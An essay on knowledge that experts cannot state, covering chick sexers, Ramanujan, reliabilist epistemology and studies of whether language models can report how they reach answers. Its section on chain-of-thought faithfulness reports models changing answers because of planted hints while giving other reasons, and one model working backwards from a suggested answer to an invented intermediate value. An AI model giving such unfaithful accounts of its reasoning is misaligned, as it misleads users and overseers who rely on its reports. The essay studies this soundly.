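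Psychologists still disagree about the role of awareness in this kind of learning, partly because of how they define the learning. The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013) points out that researchers have defined it by the absence of something, such as awareness, and that nobody can prove an absence. If participants don't report a piece of knowledge, a critic can always suggest that a more sensitive question would have brought it out.

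The case for unconscious abstract rules has weakened more. Even a sympathetic history of the field, by Reber, Batterink and colleagues in *Implicit Learning*, describes the 1967 participants as becoming sensitive to the statistical structure of the strings, which is a weaker claim than saying they learned the grammar. The experiments show that people can judge better than chance by regularities they don't volunteer when asked, but not that they reason correctly by the experimenter's rule. An accuracy of 65 per cent is also only modest support for any single judgement.

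### Sexing day-old chicks

The best professional chick sexers sort nearly 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but visible differences such as the cock's comb appear only after about a month. A sexer instead opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Philosophers often use chick sexers as an example when they discuss whether reliability is enough for knowledge.

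Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find the rule. Biederman had puzzled for almost twenty years over published photographs of male and female chicks without seeing any difference. He and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Comparing the circled areas, they found that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that this was the difference.

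They then tested the rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Each person judged 18 photographs, nine of each sex. Some then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet that described where to find the bead and how it looks: round in males, like a ball or a watermelon, and flat or pointed in females, like an upside-down pine tree. This group's accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The accuracy of the sixteen people who got no sheet fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent on their second attempt, so practice does not explain the improvement.

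Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, got 72 per cent of the same photographs right. The photographs showed mainly rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not press on the bead to see its shape change, as they can with a live chick. The novices had not learned to handle a chick. The comparison therefore does not show that a minute of reading is better than years of experience.

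Better evidence that the instructions captured something the experts use is that the novices then tended to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on individual photographs rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. If the instructions had taught a different method that happened to work, the novices would probably have misjudged different chicks.

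So one example of the knowledge that Polanyi thought could not be put into words or pictures mostly fits on a single page. The sexers could also describe more than the popular story suggests. Some of them called males "round" and females "pointy". But none of those interviewed remembered seeing simple diagrams in training. They learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and they thought of the task as learning a large number of "types".

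Somebody else may therefore be able to state a rule that its users cannot. Researchers found this one by asking the expert where he looks and then working out for themselves what was different there. But the rule does not account for the whole skill. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type of chick is, the instructed novices' expected accuracy was about 90 per cent, whereas the professionals reported reaching 99.4 per cent at work. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise the rarest types by remembering similar birds. Describing that part of the skill might take an album of examples, which would be much longer than one sentence about a bulge.

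### When to trust an expert who cannot explain

Most people who rely on an expert have no time to look for the expert's rule. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. The expert must work in an environment regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

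Chick sexing meets both conditions. Anatomy changes little from one day to the next, and hatcheries checked the results. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. When colleagues disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. But the feedback had a gap, because a sexer could hide a doubtful case by calling the chick male, and presumably nobody kept the males long enough to discover any mistakes.

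Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in units for premature babies, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers then asked them about particular babies in detail and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. As with the chicks, outsiders stated at least part of a rule that the people using it had not stated.

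Experience does not improve intuition in fields that lack regular patterns to learn. Kahneman and Klein doubt the intuitions of people who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts, because the cues available to them predict so little. They also warn against judging an intuition by the expert's confidence, since people can feel just as sure when they have no skill.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. He trusted his intuition more with each new case. A doctor with hunches about relapse has a milder version of this problem, because her own treatment can affect the outcome.

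Both conditions concern the expert's surroundings and training, so an outsider can check them without knowing the rule. They give a reason to expect that the expert has learned something, but they do not show in which cases it applies. A sexer trained on one breed might do badly on another if the bead looked different, and nobody could tell this from her years of accurate work on the first breed.

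### Ramanujan's notebooks

Mathematics is as regular as any subject could be, and mathematicians can eventually determine whether an intuition was right. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little university training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter stating about 120 results, almost all without proof. They came from notebooks he had been filling for years, which contain more than 3,000 entries, also mostly without proof.

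Ramanujan may have had reasons for the results he recorded without proof. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate and copied out only the results. George Carr's *Synopsis*, the book from which he had learned much of his mathematics, also lists thousands of results with little or no proof. But Hardy, who worked with him for several years, wrote in his obituary that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction "of which he was entirely unable to give any coherent account".

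Other mathematicians later supplied proofs for the results in Ramanujan's notebooks. The American mathematician Bruce Berndt published five volumes on the notebooks between 1985 and 1998, giving a proof of each entry, or a reference to one, wherever he could. He found that nearly all the entries were correct, apart from slips that were easy to repair. There were few serious errors, and several of them concerned prime numbers.

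Ramanujan told Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below x whose error stays small however large x becomes. One of his formulas is equivalent to one Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Rounded to a whole number, it gives 168 primes below 1,000, which is the exact number. Below a million it gives 29 too many, out of 78,498, and below ten billion it gives 1,828 too few, out of about 455 million. The formula is an excellent approximation, but Ramanujan's claim about the error is false. A theorem that Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 implies that the error eventually exceeds any limit.

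Hardy attributed the mistake to Ramanujan's ignorance of the theory of complex functions. The exact formula for the number of primes up to x includes a correction for each of the zeros that the Riemann Hypothesis is about, and Ramanujan had reasoned as if those zeros did not exist. Kahneman and Klein's second condition may explain why he didn't notice. Calculation gave him prompt feedback on small values of x, where the corrections hardly matter, and none on the large values where his claim fails.

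Another false claim in the letter fails much sooner. Dividing 1 by the series 1 − 2x + 2x^4 − 2x^9 + ... gives a new series, 1 + 2x + 4x^2 + 8x^3 + 14x^4 + .... Ramanujan claimed that the number multiplying x^n is always the whole number nearest to

(cosh y − (sinh y)/y) / 4n, where y = π√n,

and cosh and sinh are standard functions built from the exponential function. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the expression is about 1.98, 4.12 and 7.85, which round correctly to 2, 4 and 8. It continues to round correctly up to n = 19. At n = 20 it is about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true number is 7,336. Hardy called this one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made, because correcting it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

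In 1913, Hardy's only grounds for believing Ramanujan's results were the letter and whatever he could check, since Berndt's verdict on the notebooks was more than seventy years away. Hardy recognised some of the results as already known and proved others with more effort than he had expected. He later estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. This was a great misfortune for Ramanujan, but it helped anyone judging him, because he had independently reached results that other people had already proved.

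Some of the remaining formulas defeated Hardy completely. He later wrote that they had to be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". That is weak evidence by itself, since a person can imagine something strange and false. But Hardy could also calculate. One of these formulas says that the endless fraction

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + ...)))

equals (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) e^(2π/5). Both sides come to 0.998136, and a few more terms on the left give as many further decimal places as anyone wants to compare.

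This agreement supports the formula about the fraction better than the agreement at 1,000 supports the claim about primes. Every further decimal place tests the whole formula, because it concerns two fixed numbers. The claim about primes covers infinitely many values of x, and checking small ones reveals little about large ones. Still, matching decimals do not prove the formula. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, although it is within a trillionth of one.

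So before he saw any proofs, Hardy had good reason to think that most of the formulas like those he had checked were true. That was enough to justify months of work on them and an invitation to Cambridge, but not to let him use an unproved formula as a step in a proof. He had much less reason to trust the claims about primes, because success with continued fractions is poor evidence of skill in a subject where mistakes appear only at very large numbers. In February 1913, Hardy replied to Ramanujan that he was very interested in the results and asked to see proofs.

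## Do language models reach correct answers by rules they cannot state?

Hardy could learn about Ramanujan's methods only by asking him. Researchers who study language models can also choose the rule that a model learns, record the model's internal quantities while it works, and change one of them to see whether the answer changes. This lets them compare the method a model reports with the one that produced its answer.

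### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95 when asked for the sum in one word. When the researchers asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

This is the schoolbook method, and every step is right. But the researchers found two other routes inside the model, working in parallel. One estimated the sum, with quantities that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to another that represents a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers saw no step in which the model carried a 1.

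The approximate route doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to it than to any other candidate. Here the estimate was 3 too low. An estimate of 89 would have been closest to 85, and the answer would have been wrong.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit route affects what the model writes. They found that the model used the same route to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where each volume's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When they replaced the quantities for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

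They explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to add by having its weights adjusted, and nothing forced the two to agree. The reply about carrying describes a sound way to check the answer, but it isn't a faithful explanation, meaning an account of what produced the answer.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them much as we add hours on a clock. On a dial with ten marks, moving 9 places forward from 6 lands on 5, again the last digit of 95.

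Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they studied predict carries with a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. The models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units raises this to 10. A system that writes the hundreds digit first and looks only at the tens misses the carry from the units, so it may begin the answer with 3 instead of 4. When two numbers are added, one in ten pairs of tens digits is ambiguous in this way. With four numbers, the units can contribute a carry of up to 3, and three in ten combinations of tens digits are ambiguous.

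### Training a model on a rule and then asking about it

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers picked a task, trained a model on it, and then asked the model to explain what it was doing. This differs from Claude's addition, where nobody chose the method. The researchers used two fairly small models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

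The simplest of the four tasks was sorting four to eight different whole numbers in increasing order. The researchers included it as a baseline, since a model that could not explain sorting was unlikely to explain anything harder.

In another task, each question came with two tables. The first assigned numbers to several Greek letters, and the second assigned colours to several numbers. The model received two letters and had to name a colour. For example, if the tables gave 12 for α, 7 for β and green for 5, the correct answer for α and β was green, because 12 − 7 = 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the model had to learn it from examples, and the tables changed with every question so that it could not memorise colours. The researchers designed the task this way because they thought a model could not find the colour without computing the difference. If a model answered correctly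 but did not mention subtraction in its explanation, the explanation would therefore leave out a step the model had taken.

The third task was Hot Square Capture, a board game the researchers invented. Each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square up, down or sideways. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. The game has only 480 positions (16 squares for one piece, 15 for the other, and either player to move), so a computer could work out the best move in each. The fourth task was to give the first move of a chess puzzle's solution.

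After the model made a move, the researchers asked it to justify the move and say what it had changed on the board. For every task except chess, they also asked it in a separate conversation to state the rules. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the true rules and graded the replies.

Accuracy rose during training on all four tasks, but the models' explanations of Hot Square Capture and chess did not improve. The models confidently gave reasons that contradicted the rules, such as that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. They explained sorting better, though not reliably. Sometimes they said they had sorted the numbers by length and then alphabetically, an odd description that gives the correct order for whole numbers.

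Some of the success on sorting may also have been guesswork. A model that has just written a list in increasing order can look back at it and describe the order, and increasing order is an obvious rule to guess. The researchers saw how easily guessing could mislead them when they replaced subtraction with addition in the table task. The trained models often named the correct rule, but they had named it about as often before training.

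The failures also have more than one possible explanation. The models learned their tasks very narrowly. One that could sort a list did noticeably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list, so it may not have learned a general rule to report. In Hot Square Capture, a model could perhaps learn good moves for many of the 480 positions without learning what makes a square hot, much as Perruchet and Pacteau's students learned pairs of letters instead of the grammar. Long training on chess moves damaged the models' ability to discuss chess at all, so the researchers could not tell whether a model was unable to explain a move or unable to say anything sensible about the game. Finally, results from two small models may not hold for larger ones.

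A similar gap can appear without this kind of training. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked language models to improve the settings of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Their changes often worked even when their explanations were wrong, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. The gap reversed when the models tuned the settings for training another model. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their success rate was 30 points lower than their rate of correct explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only two tasks and the 95 per cent interval for the total swing is 33 to 91 points. Still, the reversal shows that a good explanation can accompany a bad answer, as well as the other way round.

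### Reasoning that leaves no written steps

A model that answers at once might be recalling an answer instead of working it out. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, measured how much models can work out without writing by having them show the solution to a problem through the language of their reply. In a typical item, the model must answer an unrelated question in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to compare the sums before it writes its first word. The correct language is never English, the language of the prompt.

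The test has 4,000 items: 250 for each of eight kinds of reasoning, including causal, moral and spatial, each presented in two orders. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75 per cent correct. Grok-2 got 67 per cent and Llama 4 Scout only 11.5 per cent. A model that ignores the condition and replies in English scores zero, so a low score does not mean that the model was worse than a coin toss at comparing sums.

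Hagendorff and Fabi also tested the models on 800 items in which English was the correct choice, and the models averaged 86.5 per cent. They take this as evidence that the models were not simply treating certain phrases as a signal to change language. But a model that always replied in English would get all of these items right, so only good scores on both these items and those that require another language show that a model is solving the problems.

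Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that some models may have used shortcuts. In a test with increasingly large sums, the model had to switch language unless a stated total was correct. The stated total was always wrong by about 20 per cent, so a model could pass by making a rough estimate or by always switching. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8 per cent on this test but only 39.9 per cent on the main one, and the researchers suspect it used a shortcut.

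Looking inside a model gives better evidence of unwritten steps. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change to h would alter the model's chance of writing each word, now or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. For any h, the lens uses this average to rank the words that h generally makes the model more likely to write.

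The researchers gave a model a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, 8, but it was high on the list in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" part of h with the "ant" part, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

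The lens also showed longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 several layers later, and finally the answer, 49. So at least some models released in late 2025 work through intermediate results in order without writing them down, and in simple cases an observer can read those results.

### Correct answers that a model ranks first but never gives

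Sometimes a model cannot state the answer itself. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model gets wrong in its replies even though its internal state distinguishes them from falsehoods. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, which label issued a record and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

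They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as K, the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method rates the correct answer higher. They could then compare scores based on the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability of writing an answer, with scores based on its internal state. For the internal score they used a probe, a simple formula, fitted on other questions, that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct.

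One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Among six of the candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K was 1. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

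Across the three models, the internal score beat the best visible score by an average of 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, but the probe ranked the correct answer first when the researchers added it to the sample.

Gekhman and colleagues describe such cases as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave its top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465, meaning the answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. The experiment shows that a model's internal state can hold information about an answer that is missing from its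 replies, but it concerns facts and does not identify any rule the model used to reach them.

### Models that report what they have learned

Other experiments have had more success in getting models to describe themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to imitate the choices of 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five respects, and for each person the researchers gave each respect a random weight between −100 and 100.

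Suppose Macbeth compares flats on two attributes instead of five, giving ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −40. Flat A scores 0.5 for height and 0.9 for area, and flat B scores 0.2 and 0.1. A totals 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = −6 and B totals 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.1 = 8, so Macbeth chooses flat B. The models received 50 such choices by each person but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues first used each model's new choices to infer the weights it was using. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not guessing from common sense. The same kind of comparison revealed the guessing in the table task with addition.

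A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. The training also improved reports of preferences the models already had, so the models had not merely learned to recite the weights from the experiment.

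These models learned their preferences only from examples, as the game-playing models learned their moves. But the question helped them a good deal by naming the five features and asking for a number for each, so the models had to fill in quantities in a rule whose general form the researchers had supplied. Nobody told the models in the table task that there was a difference to compute. Perruchet and Pacteau's students likewise showed more of what they knew when they could recognise letter pairs than when they had to describe their knowledge.

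Models can sometimes produce a description with less help. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Plunkett and colleagues built on, trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models then accurately described themselves as seeking or avoiding risk. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on individual input-output pairs from a mathematical function, and the models could then write a definition of it. This worked less reliably in small models and for complicated rules, which fits the failures of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

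A reader commenting on the 2026 study suggested that models might report a learned preference for risk more easily than the rule of a table game because training text contains many people who take risks and say so. A model that learns to choose the riskier lottery can draw on this familiar type of character, but it has no similar model for someone who converts Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them. Researchers could test this idea by comparing how well models report familiar and unfamiliar rules of equal complexity.

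*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of how models discover rules in text games, compared how well players could state a game's rules with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. Models that could state the rules therefore tended to play more efficiently. This doesn't establish that they play by the rules they state, and some may have succeeded by retrieving examples they had already seen.

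### Does a chain of thought mention what changed the answer?

In the examples so far, the models explained their answers afterward or wrote no reasoning at all. When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, researchers can test whether it is faithful by adding a cue that should be irrelevant. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the cue, only one mentioned the cue.

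The models gave reasons other than the cue for their answers. In one example, a model had to judge whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, it wrote that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box and answered "plausible". When the cue pointed to "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf.

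Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention such cues more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

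The researchers who traced the addition of 36 and 59 also traced how a cue affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model, which cannot compute this cosine directly, worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain of thought consistently arrived at those. But when the model had to find the square root of 64, it computed the root and gave 8 whatever they suggested.

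Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* shows that researchers still disagreed in July 2026 about what a chain of thought contributes. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the correct intermediate text used for a formal task with wrong or irrelevant text, and performance did not fall. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics problems had little effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, responding to other critics, at Apple, said their results depended on a quirk of training that does not affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

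In a further experiment with the game of hot squares, in 2026, the researchers let both models write any reasoning before each move and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent or wrong about the rules. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

In other cases the model clearly uses the steps it writes. The Anthropic team that built the Jacobian lens suppressed the ten strongest words in a model's internal state at each position, except those it was about to write. This harmed the model's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps, probably because the written steps held intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep internally. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to contain the real reasoning when the problem is too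 hard to solve without one. In the cue experiments, the model can use the hints without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the real influence out.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat these experiments on the most capable models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. If a summary does not mention a hint, the raw chain of thought might still have mentioned it.

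### Which internal states a model can put into words

The Jacobian lens also helps explain why a model can use information without reporting it. In one test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly answered "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear on the lens's lists. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared on the lists at three places in the passage, and the model named it correctly. They found the same pattern with verb tense.

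The researchers did a more thorough test with line length. They showed the model a passage broken into lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared on the lists. The researchers then altered the internal state so that anything it represented as a number in the forties became the matching number in the sixties, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

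When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared on the lists. The same alteration changed its answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered F, for forty-six, and the alteration changed this to S, for sixty-five. The model therefore had the line length in two forms. One guided its line breaks and had no connection with number words. The other appeared only when a question called for it and controlled the answer.

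The researchers call the wordlike part of the internal state a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information widely available. They take no position on whether models have experiences. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace held around 25 words at a time and never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the internal state, yet it had most of the influence on the model's reports. When the researchers swapped one concept for another by changing only the wordlike part of the representation, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they changed only the rest, which made up about 93 per cent of the representation, the new concept appeared there in 5 per cent of trials.

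These figures depend on the tool. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A concept missing from its lists could still be present in the model in a form the lens cannot detect. The experiments with altered states are stronger evidence, because changing the number words changed the answers but not the line breaks.

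On this account, Claude 3.5 Haiku might report carrying the 1 because its method of adding never enters the part of its internal state that controls reports. The model would then base its answer on descriptions of addition in its training data, as a cyclist might repeat a wrong explanation of balance that she once heard. Nobody has shown that this happens when the model adds 36 and 59.

### Concealed, unreported, too long or too complex?

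Most of these results support the sense of "cannot be stated" that fits the child at noughts and crosses, where the reasoner does not report its rule but an onlooker can work it out. The last-digit route in addition is the clearest case. One sentence can describe it, the researchers confirmed it by changing it, and the model reported something else. The line lengths are a weaker case, because the model could give the number when asked, although it used another form of the number to break the lines. The preference experiments show that the inability to report varies in degree and that training can reduce it.

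The board game and the table task support this sense less firmly. In both, the researchers knew a short rule because they had written it. A model's correct answers show that its method agrees with that rule on the questions the researchers tried, but many other methods would agree too, as in Kripke's problem about modus ponens.

Some reasoning is also missing because it is concealed, as when a company withholds a raw chain of thought that it could publish. The omitted hints are harder to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about a quarter of the time, so it could mention them at least sometimes, but the experiments do not establish whether it deliberately hid the others or just left them out.

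None of the experiments involved a complete account too long for anyone to read, such as the formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They also provide little evidence that a model's reasoning has no description much shorter than its weights. The chess results are compatible with there being no such description, since nobody produced a short account of how the trained models chose their moves. But the models' failure to explain those moves is evidence about their ability to report, and a skilled enough observer might still find a rule, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for sexing chicks.

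## Does a good track record justify believing an unexplained answer?

Researchers traced the steps a language model took to add 36 and 59, but most people who use a model cannot do this. They may know only how often its earlier answers were right. The first owner of the sealed box has such a record because they checked its answers against a table of primes. The second owner, who was impressed by the casing, has no record. Whether this difference affects what each owner is entitled to believe depends on what makes a belief justified.

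### Justification without reasons

Philosophers had often assumed that anyone with a justified belief could state the justification. Goldman dropped this assumption in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which several epistemologists later saw as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*.

Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He noted that the beliefs we call justified come from processes such as perception, memory and good reasoning, which generally produce true beliefs, while those we call unjustified come from wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which produce a large proportion of false ones. Reliability also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. A hiker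 who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it from a great distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability and did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

A person can therefore be justified without being able to say why. For example, someone may have had good evidence years ago and since forgotten it. Goldman also mentions people with exceptional mental abilities who cannot report the computations they perform. By this standard, Ramanujan's beliefs about continued fractions could have been justified even though he could not give Hardy a coherent account of them.

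When a person believes a machine, it is less obvious which process has to be reliable. Goldman counts only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so the box's reliability does not automatically justify its owners' beliefs. Their justification depends on how they respond to what it prints. The first owner generalises from a large sample, and Goldman holds that such inferences are more reliable when the sample is random or varied. The second believes whatever a handsome machine prints, which is an unreliable method. Reliabilism can thus explain why only the first owner is justified, although neither understands the box.

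### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The theory has more trouble when the reliable process is inside the believer. In 1980 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant named Norman. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes the case and the long debate that followed. Norman's compelling hunches are always correct, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his power. One morning a hunch leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. A reliable process caused the belief, so the simplest form of reliabilism implies that it is justified.

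BonJour argued that Norman's belief about where the president is isn't justified, whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does think so, he has no reason to, and so he can't use his clairvoyance to support his belief about the president. If he doesn't, then as far as he knows he has no way of telling where the president is, and he should dismiss the idea as a hunch.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp example raises the same difficulty without any supernatural power. In Beddor's version, a surgeon performing routine brain surgery on Truetemp secretly implants an accurate thermometer connected to a device that produces thoughts about the temperature. After he leaves the hospital, it strikes him that the temperature is exactly 74.5 degrees. He believes this without checking, and he is right. But he has no reason to think he can judge temperature more precisely than anyone else.

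Some philosophers reject BonJour's verdict. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that it depends on a highly questionable idea of what rational and responsible believers must do. Others accept the verdict and add a condition to reliabilism. Jack Lyons requires that a belief not based on inference come from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. This excludes Truetemp's implant, but Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines an alien who is born without the clairvoyance her species has evolved, but soon gains an even more reliable form through an accident with radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem to him as well justified as her relatives'.

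Goldman's own reply is more convincing. In 1986 he argued that Norman has evidence against his hunch. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed that beliefs kept coming to him from nowhere and turning out to be true. Truetemp likewise has excellent evidence that people cannot feel the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Goldman had already allowed for neglected evidence in 1979, with the example of Jones. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents tell him they are not genuine. His belief in the memories is unjustified because he has good reason to trust his parents, and he would stop believing the memories if he used that evidence properly.

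Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who sees his mother, hears the dog and clairvoyantly senses that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young for the lack of evidence to count against his power, and Beddor is inclined to think that all three beliefs are justified. Readers who disagree will think that justification requires more than reliability and an absence of contrary evidence.

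The dispute concerns only believers who have not tested the source. Suppose the adult Norman writes down 300 hunches over a year, checks each against the newspapers, and finds no mistakes. He still doesn't know how he does it, but he now has the reason to trust his hunches that BonJour said he lacked. Goldman similarly says that if people in an imaginary world learn from experience that wishful thinking works there, and rely on that experience, their beliefs are unproblematically justified.

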